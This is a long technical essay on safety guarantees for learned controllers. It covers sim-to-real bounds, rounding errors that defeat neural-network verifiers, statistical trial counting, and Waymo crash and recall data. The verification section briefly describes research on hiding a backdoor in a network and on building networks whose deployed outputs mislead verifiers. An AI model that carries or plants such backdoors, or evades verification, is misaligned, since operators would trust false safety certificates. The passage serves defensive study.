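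The April 2026 paper *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* bounds the loss of safety for one particular kind of mismatch. In a cascade system, some variables affect others but are not affected by them. A drone's tilt determines how it accelerates sideways, for example, while its position has no effect on its tilt. The learned controller trains on a simplified model in which the drone takes up any commanded tilt instantly. In service, a low-level controller has to produce the tilt, and takes time to do so. The theorem for a run of T steps is

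P(safe up to step T) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βV) / (1 − α)

where

- δ is the allowed risk in the simplified model;
- e₀ is the expected difference between the actual and commanded tilt at the start;
- α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the tilt error that remains after each step;
- β is how much error a change of command adds;
- V is the total change in the commanded tilt over the run;
- L is how strongly a tilt error affects the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity.

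The developer has to know all of these quantities or upper limits on them. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is exactly right about how the drone moves at a given tilt, so it doesn't cover a wrong mass or unmodelled wind. V accumulates throughout the flight. With L = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and no initial error, commanded tilt changes totalling 0.4 radians make the last term equal to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

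The supporting test simulated a drone moving in a vertical plane, with its goal right at a wall that it must not cross. The researchers tried low-level controllers of varying quality, each from 100 starting conditions. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also tracked the commanded tilt worst. This agrees qualitatively with the theorem, but the researchers did not calculate the bound for any of the controllers. They probably couldn't have, because the simulation's published equations contain no random noise. Without noise, even the slightest tilt error leads with certainty to a different next state, so no finite L satisfies the theorem's condition.

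### Transfer when the gap is unknown

Developers often deal with the model gap by training the controller on many variants of the simulator, a practice called domain randomisation. Mestres and colleagues, for example, randomised the thrust, drag and command delays of their simulated drone. A controller that works in every variant is more likely to work on the real machine, but this isn't guaranteed.

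*SPiDR* (2025) penalizes the controller during training for visiting states where the model variants disagree about what happens next. The resulting controllers met their safety constraints on two real robots without any training on the hardware. As Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, the formal guarantee holds relative to the assumed set of variants. The developer therefore needs a set wide enough to include the real system, but doesn't need to know the exact gap beforehand.

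Tangri and Calliess's own method, Dejavu, does not require a limit on the gap. It starts with a safe controller already in service and tests a proposed replacement on the old controller's records. This works if the old controller chooses its commands partly at random. Suppose the old controller turns left 20% of the time and right 80%, while the replacement would turn left 60% of the time and right 40%. Each recorded left turn then counts three times, and each recorded right turn counts half. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the replacement's average cost in the real environment before it has issued any commands there.

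The weights multiply over several steps. Ten left turns in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and one such run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore requires a known upper limit on the weights, and in practice keeps the replacement close to the old controller. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the replacement's expected cost and deploys the replacement only if the bound is below the permitted limit. A poor simulator leads to worse candidates and longer tests, but doesn't invalidate them.

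The word "lifetime" in the title refers to replacing the controller repeatedly. Each test has some chance of approving an unsafe controller, and if that chance were the same for every test, the sum would eventually exceed 1. Tangri and Calliess divide a total allowed chance of error among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. In their experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller was at most 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first one was unsafe.

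"Safe" here means that the expected cost, with later costs counting for less, stays below a limit. One task charged a cost whenever a simulated running robot exceeded 3.21 m/s, so a controller could occasionally exceed that speed and still qualify, which falls short of a zero-violation guarantee. The "real" environment was a second simulator, which the researchers deliberately made harsher than the one used for training. Dejavu stayed within the limit in all three tasks over 20 training runs. SPiDR did too, but it earned less reward and needed a penalty tuned separately for each "real" environment, which would be hard to do before a first deployment.

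### A drone in two simulators and a laboratory

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (October 2026) reports all three kinds of flight for one learned controller. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues trained it in a simple simulator, where the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate within one step. They then ran it unchanged in Gazebo with PX4, a flight-control program used on real drones, and finally on a physical quadrotor. Motion-capture cameras and the drone's motion sensors supplied its position, and the controller was given the location of every obstacle.

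The incursion figures measure how far the drone's centre of mass went inside an obstacle, so a rotor could touch one without counting as an incursion. The physical flights in the table repeated 10 of the 100 simulated cases.

| | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-tracking cost | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Mean deepest incursion | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | 0 |

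The tracking cost differed by only 13% between the simulators, but the mean incursion was 188 times as large in Gazebo, and the worst was 97.1 mm. A model can thus predict average flying performance quite well but safety poorly, because an extra 2 cm of error matters far more next to an obstacle than in open space. The physical drone tracked its commands worst yet had no incursions in these flights, so tracking cost doesn't reliably predict incursions.

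After about ten flights without an incursion, the physical drone flew a continuous course of 12 legs around four cylinders. It went up to 8 cm into an obstacle on one leg and had no incursions on the other 11. The researchers couldn't reproduce the exact shapes of the cylinders given to the controller, so they used stand-in objects. An incursion into one of the controller's cylinders may therefore not have been a physical impact.

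Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a margin that matches the measured gap. A margin of 97.1 mm would have covered the 8 cm incursion if the drone had otherwise flown the same path. By the formula of Akella and colleagues, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of similar flights will have incursions no larger than the largest of 100 measured ones. But this applies only to flights in Gazebo by the present controller. Training with larger obstacles produces a new controller, whose gap needs to be measured again because it will fly through different places at different speeds.

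### What the samples have to represent

For the probabilistic bounds, measurement largely replaces the assumption that the model is right with the assumption that the samples are representative. Akella and colleagues assume that all their samples come independently from one fixed distribution, and their 99.5% refers to that distribution. Their robots stopped before each measurement, so the samples covered many positions and commands but apparently no speed other than zero. A robot in service usually receives its next command while moving.

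The controller also determines where the robot spends its time. Suppose the bound fails in 0.5% of sampled situations, all of them close to a wall. If the controller puts the robot in those situations 40 times as often as the sampling did, the bound will fail in 20% of steps. If a developer can show that no situation occurs more than k times as often in service as in the sample, the failure rate in service is at most k times ε. Dejavu's weights make a similar correction when the controller changes.

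The objection applies only partly to gap functions, because they also cover places that nobody sampled. But they require an assumption about how quickly the error can change from place to place. That assumption can fail at the sharp edge of a patch of ice, and measurements taken on either side of the patch may not reveal it.

Neither approach accounts for changes over time. Tangri and Calliess don't need to know the size of the gap, but they do assume that the real system's dynamics stay fixed, and they leave changing dynamics to future work. Tyres wear and batteries age, so even a perfectly representative sample gradually becomes unrepresentative.

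Still, the new assumption is easier to defend than the old one. A unicycle is not an exact model of a four-legged robot, but an engineer can record where, when and how the measurements were taken and compare that record with the intended use. For the braking car, 600 test stops on dry roads could justify a narrow range around 8 m/s², but no number of dry stops would provide evidence about the 4 m/s² available on wet roads. The engineer must either test on wet roads too or keep the operating domain limited to dry ones.

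## Checking that the deployed program is the one that was verified

The controller in a proof is usually idealised, as the plant is. Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed program rounds those numbers to a few digits. Its output can also depend on the processor, the software libraries and the order of the arithmetic.

### Sums that depend on their order

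Computers usually store fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that it can store only the even ones. Consider

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. If the computer adds first, it has to store 2⁵³ + 1, which is halfway between the two nearest double-precision numbers, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. The usual rounding mode breaks ties by choosing the number whose last stored binary digit is zero, which here is 2⁵³, so the subtraction gives 0. If the computer subtracts the large numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

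Each neuron adds up a long list of products, so a network contains thousands of sums whose results could depend on the order of addition. Cordeiro and colleagues give several reasons the order varies: processors split a sum among parallel units, software libraries choose between algorithms according to the workload, and some libraries merge neighbouring layers to save time. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, doesn't record the order of operations.

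Rounding can also break a property that clearly holds in exact arithmetic. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in their neurons, never decreases as x increases. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) computed it in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, which keeps 24 binary digits. The result fell from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

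### The ideal output and the deployed output

Some verifiers do take account of rounding, but usually only the rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the ideal output, the one that exact arithmetic would give. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs, in an environment that may vary from run to run. The verification problem for a deployed network then becomes

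for every input x and every permitted execution e, P(x) ⇒ Q(fₑ(x))

where P and Q are again the conditions on the inputs and outputs, and fₑ is the network as computed in one particular order and precision.

Szász and colleagues proved that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. An interval method rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up to keep the exact answer between them. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that the deployed program outputs by adding first. If the verifier also added first, it would get [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer and the program's output. In general, an interval calculation that follows the deployed program's order and precision contains the program's output, because rounding to the nearest number never goes below rounding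 down or above rounding up.

A verifier that isn't given the order of additions has to allow for every possible order, and there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues argue that problems of this kind make practical soundness take far more computation. They also built networks that behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested could give wrong results on them.

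Similar results go back to 2021. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took ordinary trained networks, searched for inputs very close to the limit of what a verifier would certify, and found some for which the certificate was false. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) showed that someone could hide a backdoor (behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) in a network, and that a leading verifier would miss it even though its method was exact in theory. A very small random change to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that others were possible.

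### How much rounding matters in practice

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best measurements of the practical danger. The networks in the study are classifiers, mostly for images, and a certificate states that no input change smaller than some radius will alter the network's answer. Murray first used three image networks to test a certifier that calculates exactly and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but assumes that the network's arithmetic is also exact.

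False certificates occurred for all three networks, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use in practice for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray searched for a second image that would refute the certificate of any certified test image and found none.

Murray then altered the weights of the three networks in a way that left the certifier's calculations almost unchanged but made the rounding errors far larger. The altered digit-recognition network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the usual radius, and Murray found that at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

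For an ordinarily trained controller, rounding is therefore a small disturbance that a safety margin can absorb, provided somebody has bounded it. Take the robot that stops at a painted line, with α = 2 per second. If rounding could shift its commanded velocity by 0.0001 m/s, a thousandth of the 0.1 m/s unmodelled drift in the earlier example, the robot might end up 0.05 mm past the line. Adding 0.0001 m/s to the drift allowance D prevents this overshoot.

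When a controller chooses from a list of commands, a tiny rounding error can cause a large change in the command. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, give each advisory a score, and if two scores are almost equal, rounding could turn a weak left into a strong right. An analyst can handle this by treating both advisories as possible whenever their scores are closer than the rounding bound, and proving that the aircraft stay apart either way.

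A margin doesn't help against a network that someone built to mislead the verifier, because the difference between its ideal and deployed outputs can be as large as the builder chooses. A developer who trained the network and has controlled its files ever since has little reason to worry about this, but an operator who receives a trained network and a certificate from a supplier has more reason, because good test results are no evidence that the network wasn't built this way.

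### What the remedies cost

Murray's own remedy is to calculate a bound on the rounding errors and demand that much extra margin. Call the difference between the network's highest score and a competing score its lead. The ordinary certifier approves an input if

lead > L · r

where r is the radius and L caps how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. Murray's version requires

lead > L · r + E₁ + E₂

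The certifier calculates the lead with rounding, so the result could be wrong by up to E₁. Rounding could also reduce the lead by up to E₂ at another input within the radius. Suppose the lead is 0.50, L is 1.5 and r is 0.3. Without rounding, the lead could fall by at most Lr = 0.45 within the radius, which leaves a margin of 0.05. The certificate still holds as long as E₁ + E₂ is less than that margin. Raising L would not account for these errors, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

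The bound holds for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof covers only one. Its cost is that some inputs lose their certificates. Murray got some of them back by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the two results differed:

| Test data | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
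|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. The method certified no images for the altered networks at the usual radii. With 16-bit numbers, which some chips use to save power, the error bounds grew so large that the method certified nothing. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that issues the certificates doesn't, so a programming mistake could produce a false certificate.

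*Sound solvers.* *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) introduced JET, a verifier that rounds every bound outwards and runs on graphics processors. Tsao and Talbot tested it and four established verifiers on nine small networks. They switched off the features that look for violations by trial and error, to test only the proof methods. Under those conditions α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 network-verification competition, reported two unsafe networks as safe. It had made no mistakes on the same set of problems in the competition, where those features were on. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a graphics processor, where it can't control the rounding. Its slower version for ordinary processors controls the rounding but finished only one problem within the five-minute limit.

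JET gave no wrong answers. It found violations in two networks and ran out of time on the other seven, so it didn't prove any network safe. JET also bounds the ideal output, so the output of a deployed program with a different order of operations could fall outside those bounds.

A software verifier can analyse the C program that computes the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They also could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. For now, they are more useful for finding faults in small pieces of a controller than for certifying a whole one.

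A developer can avoid floating point by quantising the network, which means storing its numbers as small integers with a fixed scale, often in 8 bits. Integer sums come out the same in any order unless they exceed the largest number the format can hold. But quantisation changes the network, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to the quantised version. The car in the earlier example approaches a wall at velocity v = −kp, makes a decision every half second, and is safe if k is less than 2. If training produced k = 1.98 and the chip stores numbers in steps of 0.05, the stored value is 2.00 and the car reaches the wall at the next decision.

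The developer should therefore quantise the network first and then verify it with a tool that models integer arithmetic. Mistry, Saha and Biswas describe such a tool in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. It reproduces a quantised network's arithmetic bit for bit and is intended for safety-critical machines whose processors handle only integers.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that people still convert networks to the verifiers' format largely by hand, and that no tool translates the verified file back into the running program. A code generator with a proof of correctness would close this gap. CompCert, a C compiler, already has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does what the C source specifies, but that proof doesn't cover whether the C source matches the verified network.

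The code around the network needs the same attention, because it converts measurements into the network's inputs. A heating controller's network might take a scaled temperature, (T − 20)/6, where T is in °C. If the deployed code divides by 10 instead, a room at 25.9 °C produces the input that the network should receive at about 23.5 °C. The room then overheats, even though every theorem about the network is still true.

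*Verifying one exact build.* The developer can instead fix the weights, library versions, compiler settings and processor, and verify that combination. The organisers of the network-verification competition had to do something similar to decide whether a reported violation was real. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation of it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a violation counts against a tool that proved the property only if it occurs with no tolerance when a named version of one program runs the network. A tool that reports a violation that occurs only to within 0.0001 still gets its points. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases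 still depends on the choice of program.

The same build may still add numbers in a different order, because some libraries set the order at run time. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural-network computations to within a tolerance, mentions FPRev, a program that can determine the order a given machine uses. It adds that forcing every machine to give identical results slows computation and takes engineering effort. Any update to the build, even a security patch to a library, requires repeating at least part of the verification.

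### Commands that arrive late

The proof for the car near the wall also assumes that decisions come every half second. With k = 1.8, the program sets a velocity of −1.8 m/s when the car is 1 m from the wall, and the car is 10 cm away when the next decision is due. If that decision is more than 0.056 s late, the car hits the wall, even if every number the program computed was correct.

A simple network does the same number of multiplications every time, so its own running time varies little. Delays are more likely to come from other programs on the same processor, or from a safety filter that has to search for a solution. A proof needs the longest running time, not the average. Measuring it on the machine gives only a statistical bound, calculated the same way as for model errors. With 95% confidence, the slowest of 600 independent runs takes longer than at least 99.5% of runs would. At two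 decisions per second, the remaining 0.5% could mean 36 late commands an hour.

A common safeguard is a timer that issues a fallback command if the controller misses its deadline. For the car, the fallback can be to stop, which the proof permits at any distance from the wall. The timer must not depend on the program that is running late, and the proof must include the fallback command. Some remedies for rounding, such as always adding in the same order, can slow the program down. The developer should measure the timing on the final build while running every other program that will run in service.

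### Chips that differ from one another

Two digital processors of the same model normally give the same result if they execute the same instructions in the same order. Analog chips save power by representing numbers as electric currents, but small manufacturing differences make each chip compute a slightly different network.

Manufacturers usually study the effect by simulating many random variations of a circuit. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) instead calculated a reachable set, which is a set of outputs that covers a chosen range of variation. They first found that two of more than 50 transistor properties explain most of the variation in their circuit, then modelled how each of the 64 possible weight values changes with those two. For one digit-recognition network, calculating the set took 3.4 seconds, compared with over 23 hours for simulating 1,000 variants. Building the model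 takes another 12 minutes, but only once for each circuit design.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could prove much less when they allowed for a wider range of chip variation. A network for classifying tumours was right on 98% of test cases with no variation. They could prove it right on 95% for chips within two standard deviations of the design, but on only 27% for chips within three. The network may still be right in many of the unproven cases, because the calculated set is larger than the true one.

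Even the wider range doesn't cover every chip. In the four networks Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested, the calculated sets contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. A manufacturer making a claim about every chip sold would have to measure each one and discard those outside the range. The model also leaves out electrical noise and mismatches between transistors on the same chip, which they plan to add.

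## Running trials and counting violations

A trial runs the finished program on the real machine, so rounding errors, late commands and manufacturing differences affect the result even if nobody has modelled them. A proof needs a separate argument for each. But no finite number of trials can show that violations never happen; trials can only put an upper bound on how often they do.

### What a clean record shows

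Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of a violation, and that the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a violation is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

which shrinks as p grows. By the usual convention, an analyst rules out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, so with 95% confidence

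p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

Akella and colleagues' four-legged robot had ten clean hardware trials, so its violation rate could still be as high as 26%. Bouvier and colleagues' simulated arm had 500 clean episodes, which lowers the limit to 0.6%, and one highway-driving network had 1,000 clean trials, which lowers it to 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a robot that performs the tested task 20 times a day would have a violation about every 17 days.

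Some applications need far lower rates. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the customary target is about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 machines running day and night.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that p is below the limit for this particular controller. To calculate that probability, the analyst has to start with one assigned before the trials. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, recommends this approach for cars because every vehicle developer takes precautions that give some confidence in the vehicle beforehand.

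Suppose a proof and some checks have made engineers 90% sure that a controller never violates its constraint. If a faulty controller would violate it in 1% of trials, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a violation, so 300 clean trials would raise the engineers' confidence to 99.5%. If a faulty controller would violate it in only one in 10,000 trials, 300 clean trials would provide almost no evidence against a fault, raising their confidence only to 90.3%.

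### Counting miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph, this would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for less serious events, and for fleets that do have failures:

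| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. If the cars were only 5% better than people at avoiding deaths, that distance would be 215 billion miles. The top row requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

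Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that far. The company, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It doesn't yet compare death rates, because the distance is too short for a statistically significant result. Its published rates imply about 180 crashes with any injury over that distance, compared with about 1,020 for average human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. They refute any claim that the cars are never in an injury crash, but they are good evidence that such crashes are much rarer than with human drivers.

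The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not report, so the researchers read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

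IIHS also counted 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. Neither company discloses its mileage, so outsiders can't convert these counts into rates. A claim of zero crashes from such a company would be equally hard to assess, since the limit of 3/n can't be calculated without n.

### How a clean record can mislead

All these limits assume that nothing relevant changes during or after the trials, an assumption *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the "invariance of everything". The post still recommends calculating them, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

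Trials are often less independent than they look. A developer who runs a deterministic simulator 1,000 times from the same ten starting states has done only ten trials, because every repeat gives the same result. Similarly, if a drone makes 1,000 flights in 20 sessions, and a fault depends on how someone calibrates the sensors before each session, the flights count as only 20 trials for that fault. As many as 14% of sessions could then be affected.

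The trials also have to represent the conditions of use. Suppose the braking car passes 980 trials on dry roads and 20 on wet ones. The wet trials alone establish only that the failure rate on wet roads is at most 14%. In a city where the roads are wet a fifth of the time, the car could fail in nearly 3% of encounters even if it never failed on a dry road.

Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a 2026 filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concerns Waymo cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. The cars can also ask a human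 agent for advice in unusual situations, so the good record reflects both the cars and the agents.

A software update can make earlier trials irrelevant. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the affected software was first released on 20 August 2025. The fleet's miles on older releases were therefore no evidence of how the new one would behave around school buses. The resulting recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

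Waymo said that its corrected software was in every car by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record, an online case registry, the regulator opened an inquiry into the fix a year later, after finding that most of the reported incidents happened after the rollout was complete. If the reports are accurate, the update didn't eliminate the problem. It may still have made violations less frequent, because the period after the update was much longer, so more incidents could occur in it. Calculating a rate would require the number of school buses the cars met. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so a count of crashes would have missed these violations.

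The cautious policy is to restart the count with every release. By the zero-failure formula, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate in Waymo's cities. This is feasible for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but 275 million miles without a death would take far longer. Waymo instead pools data across releases, because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it. The pooled rate is a fair description of the service's past but a poor guide to faults introduced by a recent release.

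Restarting is much cheaper in a simulator. The developer can replay every old trial with the same random numbers and the new controller.

Testers can also invalidate the statistics by deciding what to do after they see the results. A controller that fails in 1% of trials has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials in a row without a failure. But if the developer submits 20 such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Restarting the count after each failure has a similar effect. Even if the repairs don't help, the developer will eventually reach 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average.

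To prevent this, the developer can fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them, including those before the latest repair. If several attempts are unavoidable, the developer can divide the allowed chance of error among them, as Tangri and Calliess did for repeated replacements of a controller.

### Bounds from samples

Statistical model checking is the name for this kind of testing when a computer runs the trials in a model. The program draws a starting state and a sequence of disturbances at random from a stated distribution D, simulates the closed loop to a fixed horizon and checks for violations. If no violation occurs in

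n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

simulations, then with confidence at least 1 − δ,

P(violation in a new scenario from D) ≥ 0 and ≤ ε

For ε and δ both equal to 1%, n is 459. If some simulations do end in a violation, the program can estimate the rate from the fraction p̂ that did. The corresponding statement is

P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, provided that n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

and the same 1% values now require 26,492 simulations. Neither number depends on how many variables the system has. This is the method's main attraction, since the work of splitting a set of starting states multiplies with each extra variable.

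Conformal prediction gives a limit on how bad the next run will be, instead of how often runs fail. Take a drone flying among obstacles, and score each flight by the deepest point it reaches inside one. After n flights, the analyst sorts the scores and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If q is that score, then

P(score of the next flight ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

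The flights need only be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same scores is equally likely; they don't have to be independent. With 19 flights and α = 0.05, q is the largest score, so with probability at least 95% the next flight will go no deeper than the worst of the 19.

With 19 flights, the conformal method limits the chance that the next flight exceeds q to 5%, while the zero-failure formula would allow a rate of up to 15%. The results differ because the conformal probability covers the 19 flights and the next one together. Some sets of 19 flights give a q that is too low, and others give one that is higher than necessary. There is up to a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that a set will give a q that more than 5% of all later flights exceed. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 flights, the same number that the zero-failure formula requires for a 5% rate.

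### Larger regions with a weaker guarantee

A method published in August 2026 uses statistical model checking during training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, applied it to a pole balanced on a cart and to a quadrotor:

1. They calculated a simple controller from a linear model, along with an ellipsoid of states that the modelled system provably never leaves. This is the mathematically certified region.
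2. They trained a neural network on scenarios from the ellipsoid, by making random changes to its weights and moving in the directions that scored better.
3. They tested the network on new random scenarios. If any failed, they added those to the training set and resumed training.
4. Once a network passed, they stretched the ellipsoid along one axis and repeated the process. If no network passed, they returned to the last success and tried another axis.

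The final region was 6.14 times as large as the certified one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so if these figures are ratios of volume, both regions grew by an average factor of about 1.57 along each axis.

Controllers trained with four more conventional methods all failed the test, even in the original regions. Their violation rates there ranged from 2.55% to 13.66% for the cart and from 5.26% to 47.62% for the quadrotor.

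The larger regions come with a different kind of guarantee:

| | Certified region | Statistically verified region |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every starting state | All but at most 1% of random scenarios |
| Confidence | Complete, within the model | 99% |
| Horizon | Unlimited | A fixed number of steps |
| Model | Linear, without disturbances | Nonlinear simulator |

Curcio and colleagues gave up certainty and the unlimited horizon, but their simulator is more realistic than the linear model. The 1% of scenarios that may fail could all lie in one part of the region. In 12 dimensions, an inner ellipsoid with axes half as long contains only one state in 4,096, so 459 random starting states would probably include none from there. A serious fault near the centre would probably show up anyway, because the drone passes through that area on its way to a hover.

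Repeated testing also weakens the claim. A controller whose violation rate is just over 1% would pass a test about once in 100 attempts, so testing 30 such controllers would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false pass. But a controller with a 2% rate would pass only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the true rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. Testing the final controller once more on new scenarios, with no further changes, would restore the stated confidence.

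On hardware, the team compared the certified linear controller with two learned ones, one of them trained with noise in its measurements and commands. They tested the cart from three starting positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The noise-trained controller always settled within 58 to 86 time steps (less than two seconds), while the linear controller took between 118 and 1,000 steps, the full length of a run. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. The noise-trained controller had the lowest average tracking error, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

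On these two machines, the controller with the weaker guarantee performed better. The tests compared settling times and tracking errors, and there were far too few of them to confirm a violation rate below 1%.

The team also tried networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the statistical test on the original, smaller region. One of the two failed to stabilise the cart. On the quadrotor task, neither completed the course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. A statistical certificate thus has the same limitation as a proof, because it applies only to the model that produced the samples. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving to real hardware. That may be right, but the final networks also had much more training, so the comparison can't show whether the larger region or the extra training made the difference.

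### Looking for failures on purpose

Random trials mostly test easy cases. A directed search uses earlier results to choose the next scenario, for example by moving the starting state in whichever direction brought the drone closer to an obstacle. One confirmed violation within the operating domain refutes a zero-violation claim, however the tester found it.

Bak and Tran used a backward search to prove that the aircraft advisory networks were unsafe, but only their random simulations gave a collision rate, roughly one in 21 million encounters. Dividing the collisions by the number of searches would have given a rate close to 100%, which describes the search rather than how often aircraft would collide.

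A tester can get a rate from deliberately difficult trials by correcting for how often each kind of trial would occur in service. Suppose roads are wet 1% of the time, but the tester runs 500 of 1,000 braking trials on wet roads. Each wet trial should then count 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times, and each dry trial 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times. If two wet trials end in a crash and no dry ones do, the corrected estimate is

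(2 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.00004

or one crash in 25,000 encounters, compared with one in 500 before the correction. The method, called importance sampling, uses the same kind of weights as Dejavu.

The correction works only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each scenario, and if every scenario that could lead to a violation in service has some chance of being chosen. A search that looks only for the worst case usually meets neither condition. If it finds no violation, the tester has no value of n to put into the formula, and the failures may lie in scenarios the search never tried.

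## Two cases in which proofs and trials can be compared

Two studies each applied both formal verification and repeated trials to the same learned controllers, and in each study one method found problems that the other had missed. In a highway simulator, verification found thousands of unsafe decisions by networks that had completed 1,000 trials without a crash. In a real hallway, a small racing car hit the walls under controllers that had passed verification.

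### Rules for a car that can always stop

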